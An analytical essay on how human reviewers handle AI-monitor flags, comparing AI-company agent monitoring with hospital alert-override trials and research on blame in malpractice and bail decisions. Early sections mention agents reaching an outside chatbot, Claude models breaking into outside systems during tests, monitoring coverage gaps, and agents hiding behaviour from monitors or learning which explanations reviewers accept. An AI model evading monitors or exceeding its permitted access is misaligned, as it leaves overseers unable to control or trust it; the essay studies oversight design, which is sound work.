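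A thousand cases in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff read. At that volume, even a 12-minute form for every case would take the whole team only about nine hours a week. The paperwork might still irritate reviewers, but it could not overwhelm them as it does at the invented company with 1,960 false alarms a month. If override costs distort decisions here, expected blame is a more likely cause than the time spent on forms.

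Because so few cases reach a person, software does most of the dismissing. When a monitor grades a case below the level that goes to a person, it in effect closes the case, with no personal consequences for anyone. The people who set the severity levels therefore have more influence over misses than any reviewer does. As a check on the levels, OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its behaviour well might escape both them and the monitor.

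If many alerts turn out to be a colleague's red-teaming tests, a reviewer can easily assume that the next one is a test too. A quick way to look up planned tests would let the reviewer check that assumption.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped 2.5 hours after the review began. These times do not show how much of the 2.5 hours went to deciding whether the flag was right and how much went to stopping the run, and a single published incident may not be typical.

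Reviewers can also judge only what the monitor reads. In October 2026 the AI safety research group METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 99.9% figure, which came seven months earlier and covered coding traffic, while METR's estimate covered agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. But on METR's estimate, about 6% to 25% of that agent traffic could not have produced a flag for reviewers to uphold or dismiss.

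### How Anthropic sorted 1,197 flags

Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats shows in more detail how a company can reduce the number of flags before people read them. For eleven months, up to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test those models. The fault also switched off logging for this traffic, so no flags reached reviewers at the time. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

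Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, review everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Anthropic then sorted them by source.

| Origin of flagged transcript | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 of the 1,197, or about 8%. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

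Sorting by origin is a sensible way to save time, since people whose job is to ask a model about weapons will set off a weapons filter, but it relies on the label being accurate. The Next Web also reports a footnote in which Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would have been in the group of 378, where staff read only one transcript in 13. The random sample offers some protection, but even if all 30 transcripts in it were clean, roughly one in ten of the rest could still be bad.

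The search is the closest thing to a published dismissal rate for human reviewers at an AI company, but it is only a loose approximation. It was a single review of old chats, and the readers worked for the company whose lapse they were measuring. Finding serious misuse would have been unwelcome news, but missing it would have been worse if it had come out later. It is unclear whether either concern influenced the readers, or which mattered more.

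In larger searches, a model also does the reviewing. After Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and that Claude reviewed all of them in a second scan. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken 85 people a year. The second scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Claude doesn't have to fill in a form or answer to a manager, so the override costs that distort a person's decisions do not arise in the same way, but it can still make mistakes that people would have caught.

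Other systems rank cases for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation with a user right after responding. It records the type of harm, whether it refused, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On one model, the method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. The method detects misuse by users, not misbehaviour by agents, but an agent monitor could use the same format. A short explanation would save reviewers some reading, but it might also make it easier to accept a flag without reading anything else.

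The number of flags at Anthropic is likely to grow. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has extended its offline monitoring, which examines records after the agent has acted, to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

### What outsiders could judge

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

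Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the changes that followed its comments were minor. An outsider can learn from a document what a monitoring system is supposed to do and what problems its owner has noticed, but would need to see the flags and the decisions to find out whether reviewers dismiss the right flags. METR had deeper access in its exercise at OpenAI, but used it to estimate how much the monitor covered and whether agents could get around it, not to test the people who review its flags.

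Neither company's figures include the rate at which reviewers dismiss flags. OpenAI's 1,000 cases are those sent to human reviewers, with no count of how many the reviewers upheld. The 30 minutes is the time a case takes to reach human review and doesn't include the time the reviewer spends on it. The figures also don't show whether closing a case requires a written reason or a second signature, whether anyone rechecks closed cases, or what happens to an employee who wrongly closes one. Without those facts, it is impossible to determine even the direction of the cost asymmetry at these companies.

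They may have a reason to keep some of this private, because future models could learn from published accounts how much of their work people read and which explanations reviewers tend to accept. That is a good argument against publishing the details of individual decisions, but a much weaker one against publishing how many of the 1,000 cases reviewers upheld and how long the reviews took, since neither number would help an agent disguise a particular action.

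## What happened when hospitals made alerts harder to reject?

Hospital researchers, unlike AI companies, have published many figures on how often people dismiss alerts. In a few randomised trials, they made alerts harder to dismiss for some clinicians and left them unchanged for others.

When a doctor orders a drug or a test by computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. It may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor follows the alert by cancelling or changing the order, and dismisses it by going ahead. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Yale University researchers, who classify alerts by how much they require of the doctor. A passive alert only displays information. A soft stop lets the doctor continue after acknowledging it and giving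 a reason. A hard stop blocks the order entirely or allows it only if a third party steps in.

Most studies of these alerts measure compliance, which is how often clinicians do what the alert suggests. Fewer measure whether the decision was right for the patient. A doctor who follows a mistaken alert counts as compliant even though the decision was wrong.

### When one click is enough

At a 793-bed teaching hospital in the United States, clinicians dismissed 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and about 60% of the dismissals were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, there were about 44 appropriate dismissals and 29 inappropriate ones. A rule that prevented every dismissal would have stopped the 29 mistakes but also blocked 44 justified orders.

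The share of dismissals that were appropriate varied greatly by type of alert. It was about 98% for alerts that warned of a duplicate drug, but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Requiring extra paperwork for every dismissal would have wasted time on the duplicate-drug alerts, although it might have done some good for patients with kidney-related alerts.

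Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found even more dismissals at two hospitals in Riyadh, where every alert was a soft stop. Between June 2015 and December 2017, physicians dismissed 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. A single prescription for 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, could set off several duplicate-drug alerts if the dose combined tablets of different strengths.

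Two clinical pharmacists then judged a sample of 307 dismissals against the patients' records. The following comparison covers the five most common kinds of alert in which they judged drugs or doses, excluding switches from injections to tablets.

| Alert | Share dismissed | Dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 98% | 89% |
| Drug interaction | 97% | 84% |
| Duplicate drug | 95% | 86% |
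| Drug allergy | 91% | 62% |
| New drug allergy | 49% | 43% |

Physicians followed about half of the new-allergy alerts, more than for any other kind of alert. But they inappropriately dismissed about 28 in every 100 of these alerts, compared with about 13 in every 100 duplicate-drug alerts. These rates are rough because pharmacists reviewed only 36 or 37 dismissals of each kind. Still, the pharmacists judged 43% of the new-allergy dismissals appropriate, compared with 86% of the duplicate-drug dismissals, and that gap is too wide to put down to chance.

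The pharmacists judged 79% of all the sampled dismissals appropriate. The sample contained as many allergy alerts as duplicate-drug alerts, although duplicates made up 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often physicians dismissed it raises the estimate to about 87%. At that rate, most of the dismissals in Riyadh were probably right, but more than half a million would still be questionable.

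Very low compliance can also be reasonable for alerts that sound serious. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who checked the orders recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and the researchers concluded that most dismissals were justified. Some alerts concerned two blood thinners that a patient had been prescribed within 14 days of each other but never took together. However, the pharmacists' agreement is not fully independent evidence, because they also dismissed over 90% of two frequent kinds of alerts and may have been just as tired of them.

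Dismissals in primary care look worse. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 dismissed drug interaction alerts and judged 158 of the dismissals inappropriate, because the combinations put patients at risk of harms such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. About 60% of the clinicians inappropriately dismissed three or more alerts.

### From a typed reason to a blocked order

Warfarin can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take NSAIDs, common painkillers such as ibuprofen. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested whether clinicians would order the two together less often if they had to respond to the warning. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a passive alert or to one that required a response. According to the trial's registration, which Veeva reproduces,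 that response was a "reason for override".

Requiring a response did not help. Clinicians who had to respond dropped the order after 25% of alerts, compared with 28% for those who saw the passive alert. A modest benefit is still possible, because the trial's margin of error runs from about 30% lower odds of an inappropriate order to roughly double the odds. But the trial showed no sign of the large change a hospital might hope for from a compulsory box. A doctor who has already decided that a patient needs a painkiller probably has a reason ready, and typing it takes seconds.

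*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of discouraging doctors at the Cleveland Clinic from repeating a laboratory test. A warning that doctors could click past without explanation stopped 42.6% of duplicate orders, while one that required them to telephone the laboratory and justify the test stopped 92.3%.

The two tools may not have applied to the same tests. The phone call stopped a little over twice as many orders per alert as the click-through but saved more than four times as much per alert ($16.08 against $3.52), so the tests it prevented must have been more expensive on average. Doctors may also be more willing to give up some tests than others, but the choice of tests is unlikely to explain the entire difference of 50 percentage points.

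In the phone-call programme described by Physician's Weekly, a committee listed more than 1,200 tests that it thought no patient needed more than once a day. If a doctor tried to repeat one that day, the computer blocked the order and showed the earlier result if available. To override the block, the doctor had to phone client services, where staff recorded the doctor's name, the test and the reason, then gave out a code that changed daily. Doctors made 414 such requests during the study, and staff granted every one.

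The staff on the phone therefore turned nobody away. Doctors screened the tests themselves by deciding whether each one was worth a call. Effort was probably not their only consideration, because a call also put their name on a record and made them explain themselves to someone. Seeing the earlier result on the screen would also have satisfied some of them. The programme changed all these factors at once, so its success does not show how much a few minutes of inconvenience would achieve alone.

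Many doctors had not read the alert. Its text told them to call, but they tried several times to get past it at the computer before realising that they couldn't. Gary Procop, who led the work, took this as evidence that an alert that doctors can click through will always produce much lower compliance. A hard stop works even on people who are paying no attention, which is useful when the rule is sound but means that they will also follow it when it is wrong for a patient.

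Over two years the programme prevented nearly 12,000 duplicate tests and saved $183,586. The clinic counted these tests as unnecessary based on the committee's list, without examining each patient's case. Some doctors may have needed a second test but given up on the call. The harm was probably small for a cheap blood test that a doctor could repeat the next day, and patients also benefited from fewer needle sticks.

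A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tried the same approach where wrongly blocking an order could do more harm. Warfarin also interacts with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and taking both makes bleeding much more likely. The team's alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

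Clinicians with the near hard stop gave what the researchers called the desired response to 57.2% of 194 alerts, against 13.5% of 148 in the comparison group. After about six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients had been delayed in getting treatment they needed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. None of them came to harm. The board had initially refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert was so clearly better that leaving some clinicians with the old system would be unethical.

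A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This measures compliance, so a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. If the clinicians with the near hard stop had responded at the comparison group's rate, they would have dropped about 85 fewer orders. With four known delays, that is one delay for every 21 extra orders dropped. This might be an excellent trade if the 85 changes prevented several bleeds, or a poor one if most of those patients would have been fine under close monitoring. A trial with 342 alerts is far too small to show which is true.

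Strom's two trials both concerned warfarin and took place at the same hospitals in overlapping periods. Asking doctors for a reason had no measurable effect, while blocking the order roughly quadrupled compliance. The amount of work may not explain the whole difference, because the drug pairs and comparison groups also differed. Doctors may have found it easier to replace an antibiotic than a painkiller. Still, the results suggest that a little extra work to override an alert can become part of the ordering routine, and that most doctors reconsider only when the extra work is substantial.

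Even though the alerts were hard to reject, 83 of the 194 did not get the desired response. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call about the combination. Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes with good reason, such as when treating patients with HIV.

### Compliance counted as success

The Yale team reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and three of those found that hard stops worked better. The fourth looked at reminders to renew patient restraint orders and found that both kinds of alert worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. According to TechTarget, no study compared rates of patient harm under the two designs. Hospitals therefore have fair evidence that hard stops change behaviour, but very little on whether they keep patients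 safer than soft stops do.

The review also found that some clinicians avoided the extra work without doing what the designers wanted. When one hospital made doctors state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, they stopped using the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. When a pain assessment was compulsory, many clinicians filled in the form the fastest way they could, even if the resulting record contradicted itself. In all three cases, the extra work applied to one way of proceeding, and people could avoid it by choosing another.

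Projects that won acceptance tended to involve clinicians in the design, respond quickly to complaints and revise the alert several times. One team thought its hard stop succeeded because clinicians seldom saw it. Strom's near hard stop also appeared rarely, producing 194 alerts at two hospitals in six months, or about one a day.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed alerts of every kind and found more favourable results. Of 69 studies, 58 reported better prescribing. The share was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among studies that compared prescribing before and after a change (50 of 56). Most of the before-and-after studies did not account for seasonal changes, and studies that found a benefit may have been more likely to be published. For drug-interaction alerts, the kind that Strom tested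 twice, only 5 of 10 studies showed a benefit.

About one in six studies examined patient outcomes. Most of these found some improvement, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. Bell and colleagues reasonably count the near-hard-stop trial as a success for prescribing but not for patients.

Other reviewers have found the same gap. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether dismissals were appropriate. The most common measures were the number of alerts and how often clinicians accepted or dismissed them. A hospital that judged its alerts by these measures would count any change that made alerts harder to dismiss as an improvement, as long as dismissals fell.

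Alerts that discourage low-value care do not reliably get clinicians even to comply. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to stop primary care clinicians from doing something, such as ordering unnecessary scans.

### Do written reasons help?

A later trial of antibiotic prescribing found that asking for a reason can work well, although Strom's painkiller trial had suggested that it was useless. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics do not cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's design. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason in the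 clinician's own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state that "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

Persell and colleagues expected this "accountable justification" to work through more than the effort of writing. Clinicians could see from the alert what the profession expected of them, and colleagues could judge their decision from the record. Not prescribing also became the default, since it needed no special action.

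Daniella Meeker and her colleagues ran the trial for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. With the justification box, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%, as MDedge reported in 2016. It also fell at the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the box accounts for only part of the drop, about 7 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Jeffrey Gerber, a specialist in infectious diseases, pointed out in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* that the control clinicians knew researchers were monitoring their prescribing. If this made them more careful, the trial understates the box's effect in ordinary practice.

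Other practices received emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. Prescribing in these practices fell about 5 points more than in the control practices, although the emails added no work to writing a prescription. Clinicians' concern for their standing among colleagues may therefore explain much of the justification box's effect too.

The benefit faded once the researchers removed the box. In the following year, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14% to 12% in the control group, according to Medical Xpress (2017). The gap between the groups shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 2. Prescribing rose less among clinicians who had received the emails, from 4.8% to 6.3%. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep such measures permanently. The box seems to have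 worked mainly by adding effort or a reminder each time, and probably persuaded few clinicians to agree with the guideline permanently.

In this trial, complying with the alert was more likely to be the right decision than in most alert studies. The guidelines for these illnesses are clear, the software suppressed the alert for patients with certain other conditions, and the researchers used return visits for possible bacterial infections as a measure of safety. A clinician could still have avoided the box by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. Persell and colleagues also planned to track prescribing for sinusitis, which should reveal any large shift to that diagnosis.

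Similarly, a review of antibiotic trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), found that measures involving accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools used alone.

In Riyadh, by contrast, the recorded reasons were nearly useless. Physicians had to choose a reason from a menu when they dismissed an alert, but they chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of dismissals and "physician approved override", which means only that a physician had dismissed the alert, for another 43.3%. They typed their own reason for fewer than one dismissal in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The pharmacists judged most of the sampled dismissals appropriate, so an empty reason did not reliably indicate a careless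 decision and mainly showed that the physician saw no point in the form.

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten American sites. Clinicians dismissed 93% and 90% of alerts at the two sites that always required a reason, and 90% overall at the eight where reasons were optional. The sites differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it agrees with Strom's result for painkillers.

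Some sites offered the same menu of reasons for every kind of alert, and one menu had 100 choices. Clinicians explained nearly 85,000 dismissals with reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". In about 40% of the dismissals that had a reason, they promised to monitor the patient or take precautions. Choosing that reason usually did not order the monitoring, so clinicians had to remember to order it separately. Others deferred to a pharmacist or another doctor, but the system did not necessarily notify that person.

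Even a reason entered without thought has some uses. Wright and colleagues note that a hospital may want proof that the prescriber knew of the risk in case of a malpractice claim, although it is unclear how jurors would view a doctor who knowingly dismissed a warning. Hospitals also collect reasons to inform pharmacists and to find alerts that need fixing. Those uses depend on the content of the reasons, which pharmacists often find ambiguous, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) report in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*.

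The antibiotic trial differed from these systems in how often clinicians had to explain themselves and to whom. Clinicians in the trial saw about four eligible patients a month and prescribed antibiotics to fewer than a quarter of them, so the box probably appeared about once a month. They wrote their reasons in their own words, where colleagues would look, and the guideline was nearly always right. In Riyadh, physicians on the wards faced several alerts per drug, many of them pointless, and had little reason to think anyone would read their answers. An organisation that wants useful reasons should probably ask for them rarely and make sure somebody reads them.

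### The doctor wants the order

A doctor who dismisses an alert can give the patient the drug or test. The phone call in Cleveland relied on this incentive. Doctors would call for a deteriorating patient but not for a second blood test they had ordered out of habit, so the orders that got through tended to be the most important ones, even though the staff granted every request.

A reviewer at an AI company usually gains nothing when the agent's action goes ahead. If dismissing a flag required the same phone call, a reviewer who was certain the flag was false would have no more reason to call than one who only thought it probably was. Whether a harmless case got dismissed would then depend mostly on how conscientious or busy the reviewer was. Requiring the call would still reduce dismissals, perhaps by more than it did in Cleveland, but it would do little to separate harmless cases from dangerous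 ones.

In a hospital, the doctor who proposes an action also answers the alert, whereas in AI monitoring the agent usually acts and a separate reviewer judges the flag. The doctor's closest counterpart is the user or owner who wanted the agent to do the work. Claude Code's auto mode already puts the burden of overriding on that person when it refuses to send code to an outside destination. Evidence from hard stops applies better to this arrangement than to one where an uninvolved reviewer fills in a form.

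Doctors also have information that the software lacks, which is one reason so many of their dismissals prove appropriate. They have examined the patient and may know that a recorded allergy was only a mild rash or that the patient has tolerated both drugs for years. A reviewer may know little about a case beyond the log and the monitor's explanation, so a 90% dismissal rate would be less reassuring from reviewers than from doctors, unless an independent check supported the reviewers' decisions.

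A required explanation might do more good in AI review than in medicine. A doctor can often justify an order from memory, but a reviewer who has to explain why a transfer of customer records was harmless may first have to find out who owns the storage address, and could discover something that changes the decision. Security analysts, whose work is closer to AI review than a doctor's is, also write explanations when they close alarms. If the explanation took too long, however, reviewers could avoid it by upholding the flag, just as clinicians avoided the chemotherapy template.

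The volume of flags limits how closely a company can copy the Pennsylvania design. If a near hard stop on dismissals led reviewers at the invented company to uphold 57% of their 2,000 monthly flags, the incident team would receive about 1,140 cases a month but could handle only 200. Real cases would then wait behind false alarms, much as the four patients in Pennsylvania waited for their drugs. The ethics board was watching for such delays and stopped the trial when it found them. A company that tracked only its dismissal rate might conclude from the drop that its reviewers had become more careful.

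## How does fear of blame change what reviewers decide?

Reviewers have to guess how much other people will blame them for a decision once its outcome is known. In most research on such judgments, participants imagine themselves on a jury. A few studies follow real decisions by judges and sports officials at times when a mistake could bring them more or less trouble.

### Missing what the machine had found

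Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist in an invented malpractice case. About half read about a missed brain bleed and the rest about a missed cancer. Within each group the radiologist made the same mistake, but the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the shares of participants who sided with the patient.

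| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed a bleed clearly more harshly if the AI had flagged it than if the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI missed the bleed too, the difference from working without AI was not statistically significant unless participants also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect".

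More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when there was no AI, so the flag added less blame than the headline figures might suggest. If losing the case costs the same with or without the flag, the flag raises the expected blame for missing a bleed by about 30%, which would lower the decision threshold by less than a quarter. But the patient sued in every version of the story, so this estimate leaves out any effect of the flag on the chance of a lawsuit. In practice, a flag on file may make a lawsuit more likely, because the patient's lawyers can find it.

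Learning that half of the AI's flags were false removed the whole penalty in the brain bleed case, but only about 6 of the 13.5 percentage points in the cancer case. The cancer patient had died, and Bernstein's team thought participants might have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

An organisation can apply this result easily. At the invented company, 98% of flags are false, and the company could show that figure to anyone investigating a leak, next to the name of the reviewer who dismissed the flag. Managers may not react as mock jurors did, but it is harder to call a reviewer reckless for dismissing a flag when almost all flags are false.

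All the radiologists in this experiment had missed something, so it does not show how people judge a doctor who follows a mistaken AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) covers both that error and overriding a correct AI. In its survey, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The dose the doctor chose harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it.

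Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, doctors who wrongly followed it scored 5.77 on average and doctors who wrongly rejected it scored 3.87. When it had recommended the unusual dose, the scores were much closer, at 5.09 and 4.55. A monitor's flag is probably more like a recommendation of the standard dose, because upholding a flag is normally the cautious choice, which nobody has to defend.

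Tobia and his co-authors predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the survey with new participants in 2023 and 2024, and their results do not support that prediction (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Among American adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. For unusual advice, accepting and rejecting now scored about the same. Recruitment differed between the two surveys, so the decline may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

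Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was at fault. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice about 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it. Expertise therefore does not seem to remove the extra blame for contradicting a machine. A reviewer's manager is more like these physicians than like a juror, because the manager also knows the work being judged.

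### The value of a second look

In March 2026 Bernstein's team published another experiment in *Nature Health*, using the same brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other twice, before and after seeing it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

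The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the difference of 22 percentage points came from how the radiologist had worked. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading twice may therefore cancel most of the penalty for contradicting the AI, although the two figures come from separate groups of participants.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as deference to the AI. Deference fits poorly as an explanation, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants more likely credited the radiologist for taking extra care, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the radiologist who read twice also read first without AI.

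If reviewers get credit for taking extra care, they need a second look only at the flags they are about to dismiss. If they get credit for independence, they have to record a first opinion of every flagged case before opening the monitor's explanation. At three minutes per flag, the invented company would need 100 hours a month to do this for its 2,000 flags. This would reduce expected blame, which is one part of the override cost, but it would make every review longer.

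The health-care news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict what would happen in real cases, and that nobody knows whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the problem. Both experiments also asked strangers to judge a radiologist rather than observing radiologists at work. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, believes that the risk of blame does affect doctors' decisions. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that biases push radiologists to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. The evidence that blame changes real decisions comes mostly from other professions.

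### A recommendation that gave judges cover

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge to describe the case, and the judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant fails to appear for trial, but not when the judge holds someone who would have turned up, because nobody can tell what a jailed defendant would have done.

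In spring 2011 the officer could also tell the judge whether the defendant's risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high, based on a checklist of yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A law that took effect that June recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because the checklist stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could use about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction.

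The recommendation followed automatically from a defendant's risk level, so a judge who already knew that level learned nothing new about the defendant from it. If recommendations work only by informing judges, the new law should have changed nothing. If they work by reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes, release without money bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for the rest. The second prediction was correct, and the rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a starting level of 31%.

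The overall comparison mixes very different defendants, so Albright also compared cases just on either side of the cut-off. Judges heard "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for a score of 14, although the underlying risk was almost the same. Before the law, the rate of lenient bail was an estimated 6.5 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it, because of the label itself and a jump in earlier felony convictions between the two groups. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate for cases scoring 14.

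Discussing the risk level was optional before June 2011. The law made it compulsory, so some of the change could have come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30% to 40% rise in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

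A second check used people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Liability, obedience or effort?

In Albright's interpretation, the legislature gave judges someone else to blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that state law had recommended the release. Judges in New York City, where lawmakers have also tried to reform bail, routinely said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. The same reasoning suggests that officials risk more blame when they go against advice. After a defendant released on low bail committed a killing, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

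The design gives better evidence that judges were not responding to new information about the defendant than that they feared blame. The legislature's recommendation also showed judges what elected lawmakers wanted. Some judges might have followed it out of duty, because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy, rather than out of fear of a scandal. Albright's model omits this motive, although it would produce the same pattern in the data.

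The effort of overriding is a less likely explanation. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. In the hospital trial on warfarin and painkillers, a similar requirement had no measurable effect. The roughly 150-page bill also changed other things, including which offences led to an arrest, so Albright dropped the affected offences from the data. Fewer than three months of cases from before the law were usable, which makes the earlier estimates noisy.

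Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. According to research that Albright cites, the release rate fell by half when US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the information.

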